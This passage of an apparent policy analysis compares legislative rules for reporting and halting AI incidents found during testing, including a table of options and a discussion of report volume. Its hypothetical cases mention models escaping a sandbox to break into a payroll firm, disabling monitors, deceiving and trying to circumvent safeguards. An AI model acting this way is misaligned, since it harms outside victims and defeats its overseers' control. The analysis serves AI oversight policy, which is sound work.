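|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption ends when effects escape | No report, no halt | Report, halt possible | Report, halt possible | Report and halt possible if working systems count as outside the test | No |
| Tests exempt from orders only | Report, no halt | Report, no halt | Report, no halt | Report; halt possible if a court sees ordinary use | No |
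| Only provoked behaviour exempt | No report, no halt | Report and halt possible if the plan named its targets | Exempt unless the plan named its targets | Report, halt possible | No |
| Outside check of containment | Exempt if checked | Exempt if checked | Report and halt possible, unless a check missed the connection | Report, halt possible | No |
| Immunity for evaluators, no exemption for developers | Report, halt possible | Report, halt possible | Report, halt possible | Report, halt possible | Yes |
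| Direct power to halt, with today's exemption kept (broad reading) | No report, no reason to halt | No report; halt possible if officials learn of the danger | No report; halt possible if officials learn of the danger | Probably report, halt possible | No |

The first rule gives the most sensible results on its own. It does not cover the sealed test but covers both break-ins, whatever the model was trying to do. Only the direct power to halt could have let officials prevent the break-ins in B and C by order, but someone would have had to warn them of the danger.

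### Rules that fit together

Ending the exemption when effects escape the test environment fits well with an outside check. The developer in case B would be exempt while the model stayed in the approved sandbox, and would lose the exemption when the model reached the payroll firm. Congress could also require that behaviour be both provoked and contained to qualify, but developers would have to report all unexpected behaviour in open-ended tests, even if it was contained.

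A blanket ban on orders over tests conflicts with the first rule, because officials could stop the model in case B under that rule but not under the ban. The ban also conflicts with a direct power to halt. Congress could avoid both conflicts by limiting the ban to contained events. It could not remove the developers' exemption altogether and also adopt a rule that keeps part of it, but it could combine immunity for evaluators with any of these options.

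The best law would probably exempt contained events from orders and require only a regular summary of them. It would require a prompt report of any event that escaped containment and let officials act on it. It would also subject tests of dangerous abilities to outside checks and the power to halt, and protect evaluators separately. Congress would not have to put all this in H.R. 9917. Representative Ted Lieu is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast, and the rules on inspection would fit better there.

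### Ordinary use under another name

Any rule that favours tests gives companies a reason to call ordinary work a test, as the company in case D did. Requiring a written plan would not stop this, because a company can write a plan for anything. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment is more useful because it excludes giving a model to outsiders if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. If Congress applied that standard inside companies, a pilot whose main purpose was to repair software would be ordinary use.

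Some pilot projects are meant both to test an AI agent and to get work done, and lawyers could argue at length about which purpose was primary. A simpler rule would treat a test as ordinary use whenever the company relied on the agent's work. The company could still measure the agent's performance, but it would have to report a disabled monitor as it would in any other use.

Companies might also stretch the meaning of "controlled environment". If a model left its sandbox and took over the payroll department's computers, the company could claim that its whole network had been part of the test. Recording the limits of the environment before each test would prevent most such claims.

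### Too many reports

A law that covered every contained event could overwhelm the agency receiving the reports. Suppose five developers each ran one experiment a day that produced 200 contained deceptions. The agency would get 1,000 reports a day. If each report took two hours to read, the agency would need 250 people working eight-hour days. If each developer sent one summary a day instead, two people could read them all.

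Moran's bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to define the reportable categories clearly and avoid needless duplication, but the bill's list of categories would make that hard. It covers any behaviour showing that a model is attempting to "circumvent safeguards", however slight the danger. Coding agents in ordinary use may try to get around a restriction many times a day. Congress should add a threshold of seriousness or let developers summarise minor attempts.

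A developer might also have to report the same escape separately to Homeland Security under H.R. 9917, to Commerce under Moran's bill, and to California and New York under state law, each with its own deadline. A shared form would save the company's engineers some of this work in the first two days, when they should be containing the model.

A company could bury a break-in on page 400 of a monthly summary. Any incident that affected an outsider should therefore require a separate report, with the victim's name on the first page.
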